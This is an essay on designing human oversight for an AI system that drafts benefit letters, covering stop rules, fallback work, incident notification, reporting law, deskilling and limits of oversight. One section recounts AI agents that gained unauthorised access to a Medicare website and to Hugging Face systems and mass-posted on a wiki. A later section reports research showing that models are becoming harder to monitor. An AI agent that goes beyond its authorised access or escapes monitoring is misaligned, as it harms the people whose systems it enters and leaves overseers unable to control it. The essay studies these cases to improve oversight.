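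When Knight Capital's system suddenly failed, its staff tried undoing the latest change. That is often a good guess, but here it made the losses worse, at a time when the firm was losing about $10 million a minute on average. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess would have delayed the repair without adding to the losses.

The SEC also concluded that a second technician, or a procedure for reading the emails, could have prevented the loss, though that is easier to see afterwards. Large firms generate many automatic messages, and staff who had to treat every one as an alarm would probably miss the one that mattered. The argument for a written stop rule is stronger because a position far above the account's limit was reason enough to stop, even if nobody had foreseen the old program. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action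 under a rule on controlling market access.

The benefits office's written rule should let people pause a batch or stop the system without first explaining the fault, and promise not to penalize them for a stop made in good faith. The office also has to hold back letters already on their way, which may be in a print queue or with a mailing contractor. It can test this before deployment by stopping a trial batch and checking whether any letter still goes out.

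The supplier may offer to restore last month's version of the drafting system, but doing so could repeat Knight's mistake. If benefit rates rose on 1 April, the March version might put the old rates into every letter. The office should test a restored version as carefully as a new one.

### Working without the system

Claimants still need decisions while the system is off. If a caseworker takes 30 minutes to write a letter, 1,000 letters a week take 500 hours, and five caseworkers can write only about 350 of them. The other 650 claimants would have to wait, and a late award can hurt someone as much as a wrong one. An office with no plan for those 650 will be reluctant to stop the system, whatever trigger the office has set.

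One fallback is to let the system keep drafting but send nothing until a caseworker has spent ten minutes comparing each letter with the file. This would occupy five caseworkers for nearly the whole week. This fallback suits faults that people recognise easily once they know about them, such as a wrong date. If caseworkers tend to miss the fault, such as a plausible but mistaken reason for refusal, they would have to write the letters themselves.

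The office can decide beforehand which letters it would write first. Letters to people who would otherwise have no money should come before letters renewing a payment at the same amount, which the office may be able to keep paying without a new letter. It can also prepare templates and agree with another office to borrow staff. It can't know how long a stop will last, but it can require the head of decisions to ask for help after a set time, perhaps three days.

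Caseworkers who have spent a year only editing drafts will probably write more slowly than they used to, so the estimate of 30 minutes may become too optimistic. Working without the system for one day every few months would show how many letters they can produce and keep them in practice.

### Letters already sent

How long it takes to find earlier letters with the same fault depends on the kind of fault and on what the office has recorded. If the office stores the text of every letter with its date and the system version, a program can find all the wrong appeal deadlines in minutes. But someone has to reread the letters to find refusals that overlooked a note in the file, because no program can reliably find them all. At ten minutes each, rereading 2,000 letters takes 333 hours, or nearly two weeks for five caseworkers who do nothing else.

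By then some claimants would have run out of time to appeal, so the caseworkers should start with refusals and reductions. There are 200 of these a week, which leaves 400 to read, and five people could finish them in about two days.

The search should go back to the last change in the system rather than stop at the first error anyone noticed. An earlier audit that found nothing is weak evidence that the fault had not yet begun. If a fault affects 1% of letters, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected letters. If nobody knows of a change, the auditor can sample earlier and earlier weeks until the fault no longer appears.

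Correcting old letters also raises legal questions that the office can answer before any errors occur. Its legal adviser can find out whether a reissued decision starts a new appeal period, and whether the office must reclaim money it overpaid through its own error. If a claimant appeals late because the office gave her the wrong deadline, the tribunal decides whether to hear her, but the office can at least commit to admitting its mistake to the tribunal in writing.

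### Who told whom about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, and the government learned of it in September. The case is an unusually well-documented example of slow notification, though it has little to do with checking letters because the agent had not drafted anything for the government.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model got into non-public parts of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, and Bot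 Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent enters the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
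| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

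The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done, and at least 29 more to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

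OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August, marked it as preliminary and corrected it later. An early notice can be wrong and cause needless alarm, which is a reasonable argument for waiting, but here the wait did not produce a reliable account. In the email, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. The public statement released 18 days later, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

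The government then took about nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, though well tested for malicious attacks, were not designed for a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

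OpenAI also had difficulty categorizing incidents. Its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company treated this as *misalignment*, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions. But when its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it followed its procedure for security incidents. In both cases the agents had interfered with somebody else's website, and the owners had the same interest in knowing about it.

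The benefits office can avoid this problem by basing its notification rules on an error's effects, whatever staff call the error. Staff should ask whose money, rights or personal data it affects, and tell those people. The office should also give the supplier the names and phone numbers of a person who must act on warnings and a deputy, so that the supplier doesn't send warnings to a general inbox.

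Deciding when to tell claimants is harder. If 100 of 2,000 letters are wrong, a warning to everyone would worry 1,900 people whose letters are correct. But if the office waits until it has re-read every letter, some of the 100 may lose their chance to appeal. A sensible compromise would be to write immediately to the 400 people whose claims were refused or reduced, telling them that the office is rechecking their decisions and that they should not let the appeal deadline pass. The office would write to the rest only if a caseworker found an error in their letters. It can draft both letters before deployment, leaving blanks for what went wrong, the correct decision, what the claimant can do and by when.

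### Reporting deadlines in law

Several laws set a deadline for telling the authorities about incidents involving AI.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
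| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful AI models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

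A reporting deadline can only shorten delays that occur after it starts running. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, the company would have had to report it by 15 August. A 15-day deadline would have given it until 27 August. Neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, or the nine days the news took to pass through the government. If the deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, the company also has some room to delay reporting by taking longer to decide.

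The law must also cover the type of event. California's list consists mainly of events that involve death, injury or the risk of a catastrophe, so the Medicare breach would probably not have triggered its reporting deadline. Australia had no deadline for such reports either. The government's review recommended that it "consider" a mandatory one. The government accepted all of the review's recommendations, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule or start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", a term that leaves more room for dispute than a deadline in hours would.

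The California and New York laws apply to developers, so they would not bind the benefits office. Article 73 of the AI Act would require the supplier to report serious incidents once the Act's high-risk rules reach benefits systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 26, the office would have to tell the supplier immediately about any serious incident it found, and then the authorities. One wrong deadline would probably not count as a serious incident, but a fault that led the system to refuse disabled claimants unlawfully might. Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete first report, so the supplier would not need to wait until it had all the details.

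If a letter discloses one claimant's details to another, EU data protection law already requires the office to tell the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the disclosure, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the office must also tell the person whose details were disclosed.

Somebody has to judge which incidents are serious enough to report, which is a lot of work in a large agency. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, counted 6,042 privacy incidents at Services Australia in the three years to mid-2025, or about 2,000 a year. The agency reported 89 breaches to the privacy regulator in the last of those years. A threshold like this spares the regulator many trivial reports, but an agency can also use it to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents. The benefits office should write down its criteria, name the person who applies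 them, and have that person record a reason for each decision not to report.

### Finding the cause and restarting

Before anyone repairs the drafting system, the office and its supplier should save a copy of the faulty version, its instructions, the claimants' files as they were, and the letters. Otherwise the repair may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, providers must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

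An escaped error has two causes, the fault that produced it and the weakness in the check that let it through. If the office finds only why the system wrote the wrong deadline, the next similar fault may pass the same weak check. Knight had made this mistake before its large loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data when the market opened, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added a checklist item. According to the SEC, it did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any of its systems.

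The office could respond just as narrowly to the wrong deadline by editing one line of the drafting system's instructions. A broader response would be to find out which other dates the system works out for itself, such as the start of a payment, and have an ordinary calendar program supply them all. The office would also ask why its date check had not held the letters back.

Sometimes nobody will find the cause. The supplier may be unable to explain why the model failed to use a note in one file but used a similar note in another. The office could still resume using the model if it added a check for that fault, such as having a caseworker search the file for evidence that some of the money belongs to someone else before any refusal based on savings.

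The office can require a set number of clean drafts before restarting. If the fault affected 5% of letters, 59 new drafts without it would give the office 95% confidence that the rate is now below 5%. Reading them would take about ten hours. Showing that errors of all kinds are again below 0.85% would require 352 drafts with no errors, which would take nearly 60 hours to read. The office could require the smaller test before it restarts with full awards only, and the larger one before it returns to normal. Someone other than the person who made the repair should judge the tests.

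These conditions are best set in advance, because the backlog may grow by 650 letters each week the system is off. The head of decisions will have good reason to hurry, and if she relaxes a condition, she should have to record why.

### Blame-free reporting and personal accountability

The auditor reads only one released letter in ten, so the office depends on people to report most of the errors she doesn't see. A caseworker who later realises that she overlooked a note in a file may be the only person who knows. If she could lose a promotion by reporting it, she has a strong reason to say nothing and hope that the claimant appeals.

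Aviation has acted on this argument for decades. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, except in the case of crimes or accidents. When Denmark gave its air traffic controllers legal protection in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. More reports let an organisation learn from mistakes it would otherwise not hear about, though the increase does not show that controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards.

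The first argument for personal accountability is that the claimant lost money because somebody did not do their job, and if the office replies that "the system" failed, she has nobody to hold to account. People may also take more care when carelessness has consequences. Above all, blame-free reporting protects staff but achieves little when their superiors are the ones keeping quiet. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had published it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had also known for weeks and had kept it hidden.

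Australia is considering a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for that level of responsibility. According to Information Age, it would apply to a company whose AI model causes harm if the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old test runs, but a company that expects prosecution for whatever it finds has a reason not to do such a review. A law that punishes companies for failing to look, or for hiding what they found, would give them a reason to look and to report the results.

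The two approaches conflict most sharply when an honest report reveals serious carelessness. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the error at once, but she had overridden a safeguard on the medicine cabinet and missed warnings on the drug itself. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored too many warnings for this to be an ordinary slip. They could be right, and so could the many nurses who protested that the verdict would teach others to hide their mistakes.

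Organisations usually protect people who make honest mistakes and punish recklessness and concealment. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between the two matters more than where they draw it. A manager who set an impossible workload has an interest in calling the resulting errors careless.

The benefits office could therefore promise not to discipline a caseworker for an error she reports within two working days, unless she knowingly approved a letter without reading the file. Reports would go to the legal adviser, who does not manage the caseworkers and would also decide whether the exception applied. The promise would not protect a caseworker who hid an error, or the head of decisions if she ignored the reports. If three caseworkers report the same wrong deadline and she leaves the system running, she should be held responsible for the letters that follow.

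## Whether rules written in advance hold up in use

Before the first letter goes out, the benefits office can name its owners, write its reference list, set its triggers and promise not to punish honest reports. These arrangements will still protect claimants a year later only if five premises hold:

1. People can foresee the errors that matter.
2. Staff will follow the written rules.
3. The drafting system and its work will stay much the same.
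4. Caseworkers will stay able to check letters.
5. People will be able to judge the work of more capable systems.

Critics have attacked every one of these premises, in some cases decades before anyone used AI to write letters. A premise can also be partly true. If the office foresees most errors, its rules can still catch those.

### Foreseeing the errors that matter

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents often come from combinations of small failures that nobody had anticipated. Two properties make a system prone to them. It is *interactively complex* if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. It is *tightly coupled* if each event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in a system with both properties, and that extra safety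 devices could make them more likely by adding parts that can interact.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not help because workers had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system until a relief valve opened, as it should, but the valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded the valve had closed, but this meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

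The benefits office's software could easily be misleading in the same way as the light. It might display "held" as soon as a caseworker presses the hold button, whether or not the mailing contractor has kept the letter back.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, disputes Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and was not harmed. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Someone had foreseen the dangerous combination, and the failure was in communicating it. This is a reason for the office to require its supplier to report faults that other customers find.

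Some errors will still be new to everyone. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) points out that trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody knows about, and that written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Seeded errors have the same limit because, as Gan and Gan (2026) observe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, they measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

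But the office can stop errors it did not foresee by holding letters, just as a meat plant must hold its product when something unforeseen goes wrong. The office also has an advantage over a reactor because its work is loosely coupled, meaning that one letter does not cause the next and most can wait a day. It would lose this advantage if it connected the drafting system directly to its payments, so that an approved letter stopped someone's money the same night. Leaving a day between approval and effect would give people time to notice errors that no rule describes.

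Bainbridge recommends that training for unfamiliar faults teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. A trainer can also use events that she knows about but the trainees don't. The legal adviser could invent a fault, put it into a practice batch and see whether the caseworkers notice it, whom they tell, and how long it takes to stop the batch.

### Following the written rules

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, what managers and rule-writers have in mind, from *work-as-done*. In his account, the gap comes less from laziness than from rules that leave out problems such as a missing file, an interruption or a second deadline. People adjust what they do to get through the day, often giving up some thoroughness for speed, and these adjustments are usually why the work succeeds. Workers can slow an organisation down without striking by following every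 rule to the letter.

The nurses in Sydney did nearly all the double-checks their hospital required, but almost none of them independently, which shows how wide the gap between a written rule and practice can be. Bainbridge describes an older case in which managers made control-room operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

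A caseworker could likewise get around the office's rule that she must decide a refusal before seeing the draft. On a busy afternoon, she could enter "refuse" for every claim without opening the file, then read the drafts and change her entry wherever a draft awarded the payment, and the software would still record that she had complied every time.

Evidence from surgery suggests that hospitals can adopt the same written rule and see very different results. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of operations after eight hospitals adopted a checklist from the World Health Organization. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant change in the death rate at 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced surgical checklists (0.71% before and 0.65% after), although the hospitals reported using them almost every time. Perhaps the Ontario teams ticked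 the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to start. The first study may also have overstated the benefit, since it compared hospitals only with their own earlier results.

An organisation can answer Hollnagel's objection by looking at how people do the work and changing the rules to reflect what it learns. The head of decisions could sit with a caseworker for a day each month and ask which rules she works around. If a workaround is better than the rule, it should replace the rule. If the caseworker skips a check because she has no time, the head has to give her time for it or admit that the office does not have that check.

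An agency can issue guidance without having a good way to tell whether people follow it. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

Measuring compliance can encourage box-ticking. If the software rejects any decision made within two minutes of opening the file, a caseworker can open the file and wait without reading it. A test that plants errors in the files is harder to pass this way, because she gets credit only for finding them.

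### Keeping up with changes to the system

Rules can also go out of date even when everyone follows them. The laboratories that introduced autoverification had to revise their limits after comparing the program's decisions with those of their staff. The benefits office also faces changes, such as new benefit rates and updates from its supplier. Refusing all updates would leave known faults unfixed.

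The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out a middle course for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer would often need fresh permission for an important change to its software. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, it describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts:

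- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It covers how often they may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether they affect every device or only those at certain sites.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It includes the data, the pass marks and the conditions for returning to the earlier version.
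- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, by itself and in combination with the others, and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Two details of the protocol would suit the benefits office. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer should test on data kept out of training and verify that features it did not mean to change still work as well as before. An update that corrects appeal deadlines might make the drafting system worse at reading bank statements, which a test of deadlines alone would miss.

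The plan covers only limited changes within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk, who are lawyers, give examples from the guidance. A manufacturer could plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms, but could not use the plan to add a new kind of prediction. It could extend a tool for examining skin lesions to more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but could not add heat imaging or offer the tool directly to patients. A change that fails the plan's tests falls outside it, and so do most changes to the plan itself. For these changes, the manufacturer would usually have to apply again.

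The office could put a similar plan in its contract. The plan might let the supplier improve the layout of letters, enter new benefit rates and correct known faults, as long as each new version handled the office's 20 documented test cases correctly. Drafting letters about a new benefit would fall outside the plan. Replacing the underlying model probably would too, because it can change everything about the letters at once and isn't a specific, limited change. For either change, the office would repeat its trial.

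Such a plan covers changes that somebody decides to make, but it cannot list changes in the claimants. If a large factory closes, the office may receive hundreds of claims from people with redundancy payments, a kind of claim the system has rarely processed, and the error rate may rise although nobody has changed the software. The FDA guidance handles this through monitoring after release, and the office has its weekly audit for the same purpose. The guidance shows that a regulator considers planned changes workable, but not that devices updated this way are as safe as those whose makers apply again for each change.

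### Staying able to check

Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the practice people need when it fails. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine control the plant "may now be an inexperienced one". The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator then needs more skill than before. Knowledge fades too, as manual skill does. People develop it only by using it and seeing the result, and they retrieve it less easily when they seldom use it.

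Bainbridge also reports a worry that later operators of an automated plant will lack the skills that the first operators learned by running it by hand and still rely on. In the benefits office, caseworkers who wrote refusals for ten years may check AI drafts well, but someone who joins after the system arrives may never have written a refusal. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

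The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI, some before their centres introduced the software and some afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

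Nobody assigned patients at random, so the fall may have other causes, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Sánchez likewise treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

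A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
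|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The trial is weaker evidence of no harm than it first appears, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The results for the experienced doctors are also compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%.

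The two studies may also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people work unaided again. That would be somewhat reassuring for the benefits office, but if its system failed suddenly, its caseworkers would be like the Polish doctors, working unaided without having had time to recover any lost skill.

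Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this situation. An organisation relies on an automated checker and on people, and decides how much to spend on keeping the people in practice. The model measures both in terms of d′, the sensitivity to errors used in signal detection theory. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

d′² = basic ability + trained expertise + automated checker

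Gan and Gan assume untrained people have a basic ability of 0.25 and fix the false alarm rate at 5%. In their example, the organisation with the best checker, which contributes 16, keeps trained expertise of only 0.48. With basic ability included, the total is 16.73, so d′ is about 4.1 and the organisation detects 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the remaining 0.73 gives a d′ of about 0.85, and detection falls to 21.5%.

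| Automated checker | Trained expertise kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error. They still let expertise decline because each extra unit of it catches fewer additional errors when the checker is good, while practice costs the same. Their choice is worthwhile over the long run, when the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

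These figures come from a simulation with invented costs and no fixed unit of time, so they do not predict what would happen in an office. The model also assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence, though in practice they often make the same errors. The model adds to Bainbridge a reason why a well-run organisation would drift into this position. An organisation that bears less of the harm drifts further. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

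A promise to retrain people after a failure does not fill the gap, because training takes time. Suppose caseworkers lose 10% of their remaining expertise each month and new training first helps four months after the system fails. By the fourth monthly round of decisions, they will have had three such losses, so they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the expertise the work requires.

Some regulators already require recent practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator keeps an active licence only by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the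 previous 90 days.

Some evidence supports this approach. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a difficult landing approach by hand. But a rule that counts landings does not ensure that pilots practice the hardest part of the job. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

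Caseworkers will keep practising refusals if they actually decide each one before seeing the draft, but they will lose practice at full awards because most of those go out unread. The office could have each of its five caseworkers decide ten awards a month from the file alone, which would take about 25 hours a month in total at half an hour each. It should also test them without the AI judge or the automatic flags. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases can distinguish people who catch half the errors from people who catch 90%, but cannot detect a small decline from one period to the next.

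If the automatic checks fail, the caseworkers can hold letters on weaker suspicion. In the model, the organisation with the best checker raises its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%. For the office, this would mean holding about 145 more correct letters a week. The alternative is to send nothing until the checks work again.

### Judging more capable systems

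Practice maintains people's skills, but those skills may not be enough if AI systems become better than the people who check them. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a person who monitors a computer has an "impossible task" if engineers installed it because human judgment was inadequate for the decision. That person has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting what the computer decides.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies a related problem in AI *agents*, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's *monitorability* is how well a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor can be a person but is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and any reasoning it writes out. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before their release and report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026)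 that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, for example, that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based on 25 expert interviews, covers risks to audits of models before deployment and investigations after incidents, as well as to monitoring. The audits and investigations correspond roughly to the benefits office's trial and its search for the cause of an error, so a system that was harder to understand would weaken both of these as well as the weekly checks.

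In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. This reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

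Both findings concern powerful models that might act against their developers' intentions, whereas the office's system only drafts letters. The caseworkers also don't need to be cleverer than the system to check most of what it writes. An output with a firm reference, such as an appeal deadline, is no harder to check when its author is more capable. People can likewise rely on the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without following it.

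The reasons for a refusal are less secure, because a very capable system could write a persuasive case for a wrong decision. The law entitles a claimant to reasons she can understand and a tribunal can test, so a caseworker who cannot follow a draft's reasoning can reject it on that ground alone. Bainbridge proposed something similar for control rooms, where a computer whose decisions a person must check in detail would have to use methods, and work at a speed, that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

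This reply works only while an organisation is willing to give up some of what the system can do. It also fails where no firm reference exists and results take years, as with a long-term investment plan or a new line of research. For such work the fifth premise may well be false, and a person's approval would then be little more than a formality. The organisation can still limit what the system can affect, or not use it for that purpose.

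### When oversight becomes an excuse

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm even when officials mean well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output. The policies then legitimise systems that agencies should not be using, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. If something goes wrong, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

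Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its workings secret. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges could keep using such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warnings could discount a misleading score.

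Careful checking can make a bad scheme look sound, even when the checkers make no mistakes. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, although many had earned it in a few months. The method had no legal basis. An official who compared each debt notice with the scheme's formula would have found most of them correct. Engineers call this kind of check verification. The scheme needed validation, which tests whether the formula itself is right for its purpose.

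Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should need approval before it adopts the system. Gaube and colleagues cite Green when they concede that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. They measure oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which offers a way to judge an agency's evidence.

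His criticism rules out treating a well-written plan as a reason to go ahead, but it isn't an argument against planning, because he asks agencies to settle more before they adopt a system. The benefits office would have to decide before a trial what result would make it give up the idea. It might require its caseworkers to catch at least 80% of seeded errors in refusals, and keep writing refusals by hand if they caught fewer. A trial with 100 seeded errors would measure the caseworkers' catch rate to within about eight percentage points.

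The comparison should include the letters that caseworkers write without AI, because demanding evidence only from the new arrangement favours the old one, whatever its faults. Suppose caseworkers make an error that matters in 4% of their own letters, and an AI system does so in 3%. If the office rejected the system because the office could not prove that the checks on it worked, claimants would be slightly worse off and might also wait longer for their letters.

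The office has paid for the system and wants it to succeed, so it is badly placed to judge the trial alone. An outside reviewer helps, but how much depends on the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Without that statement, readers could not have known whether the published review was complete. The office could avoid this doubt by giving its reviewer the letters and files under a duty of confidentiality, and by agreeing before the trial to publish the reviewer's findings whatever they were.

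A trial held before adoption also cannot measure how well caseworkers will check drafts after two years of reading them, or how well people who have never written a letter will check them. Caseworkers in the trial have just spent years writing letters, and they know that someone is studying their work. The approval should therefore lapse after a year unless the office can show, from new tests and from its audits of sent letters, that the checks still work.
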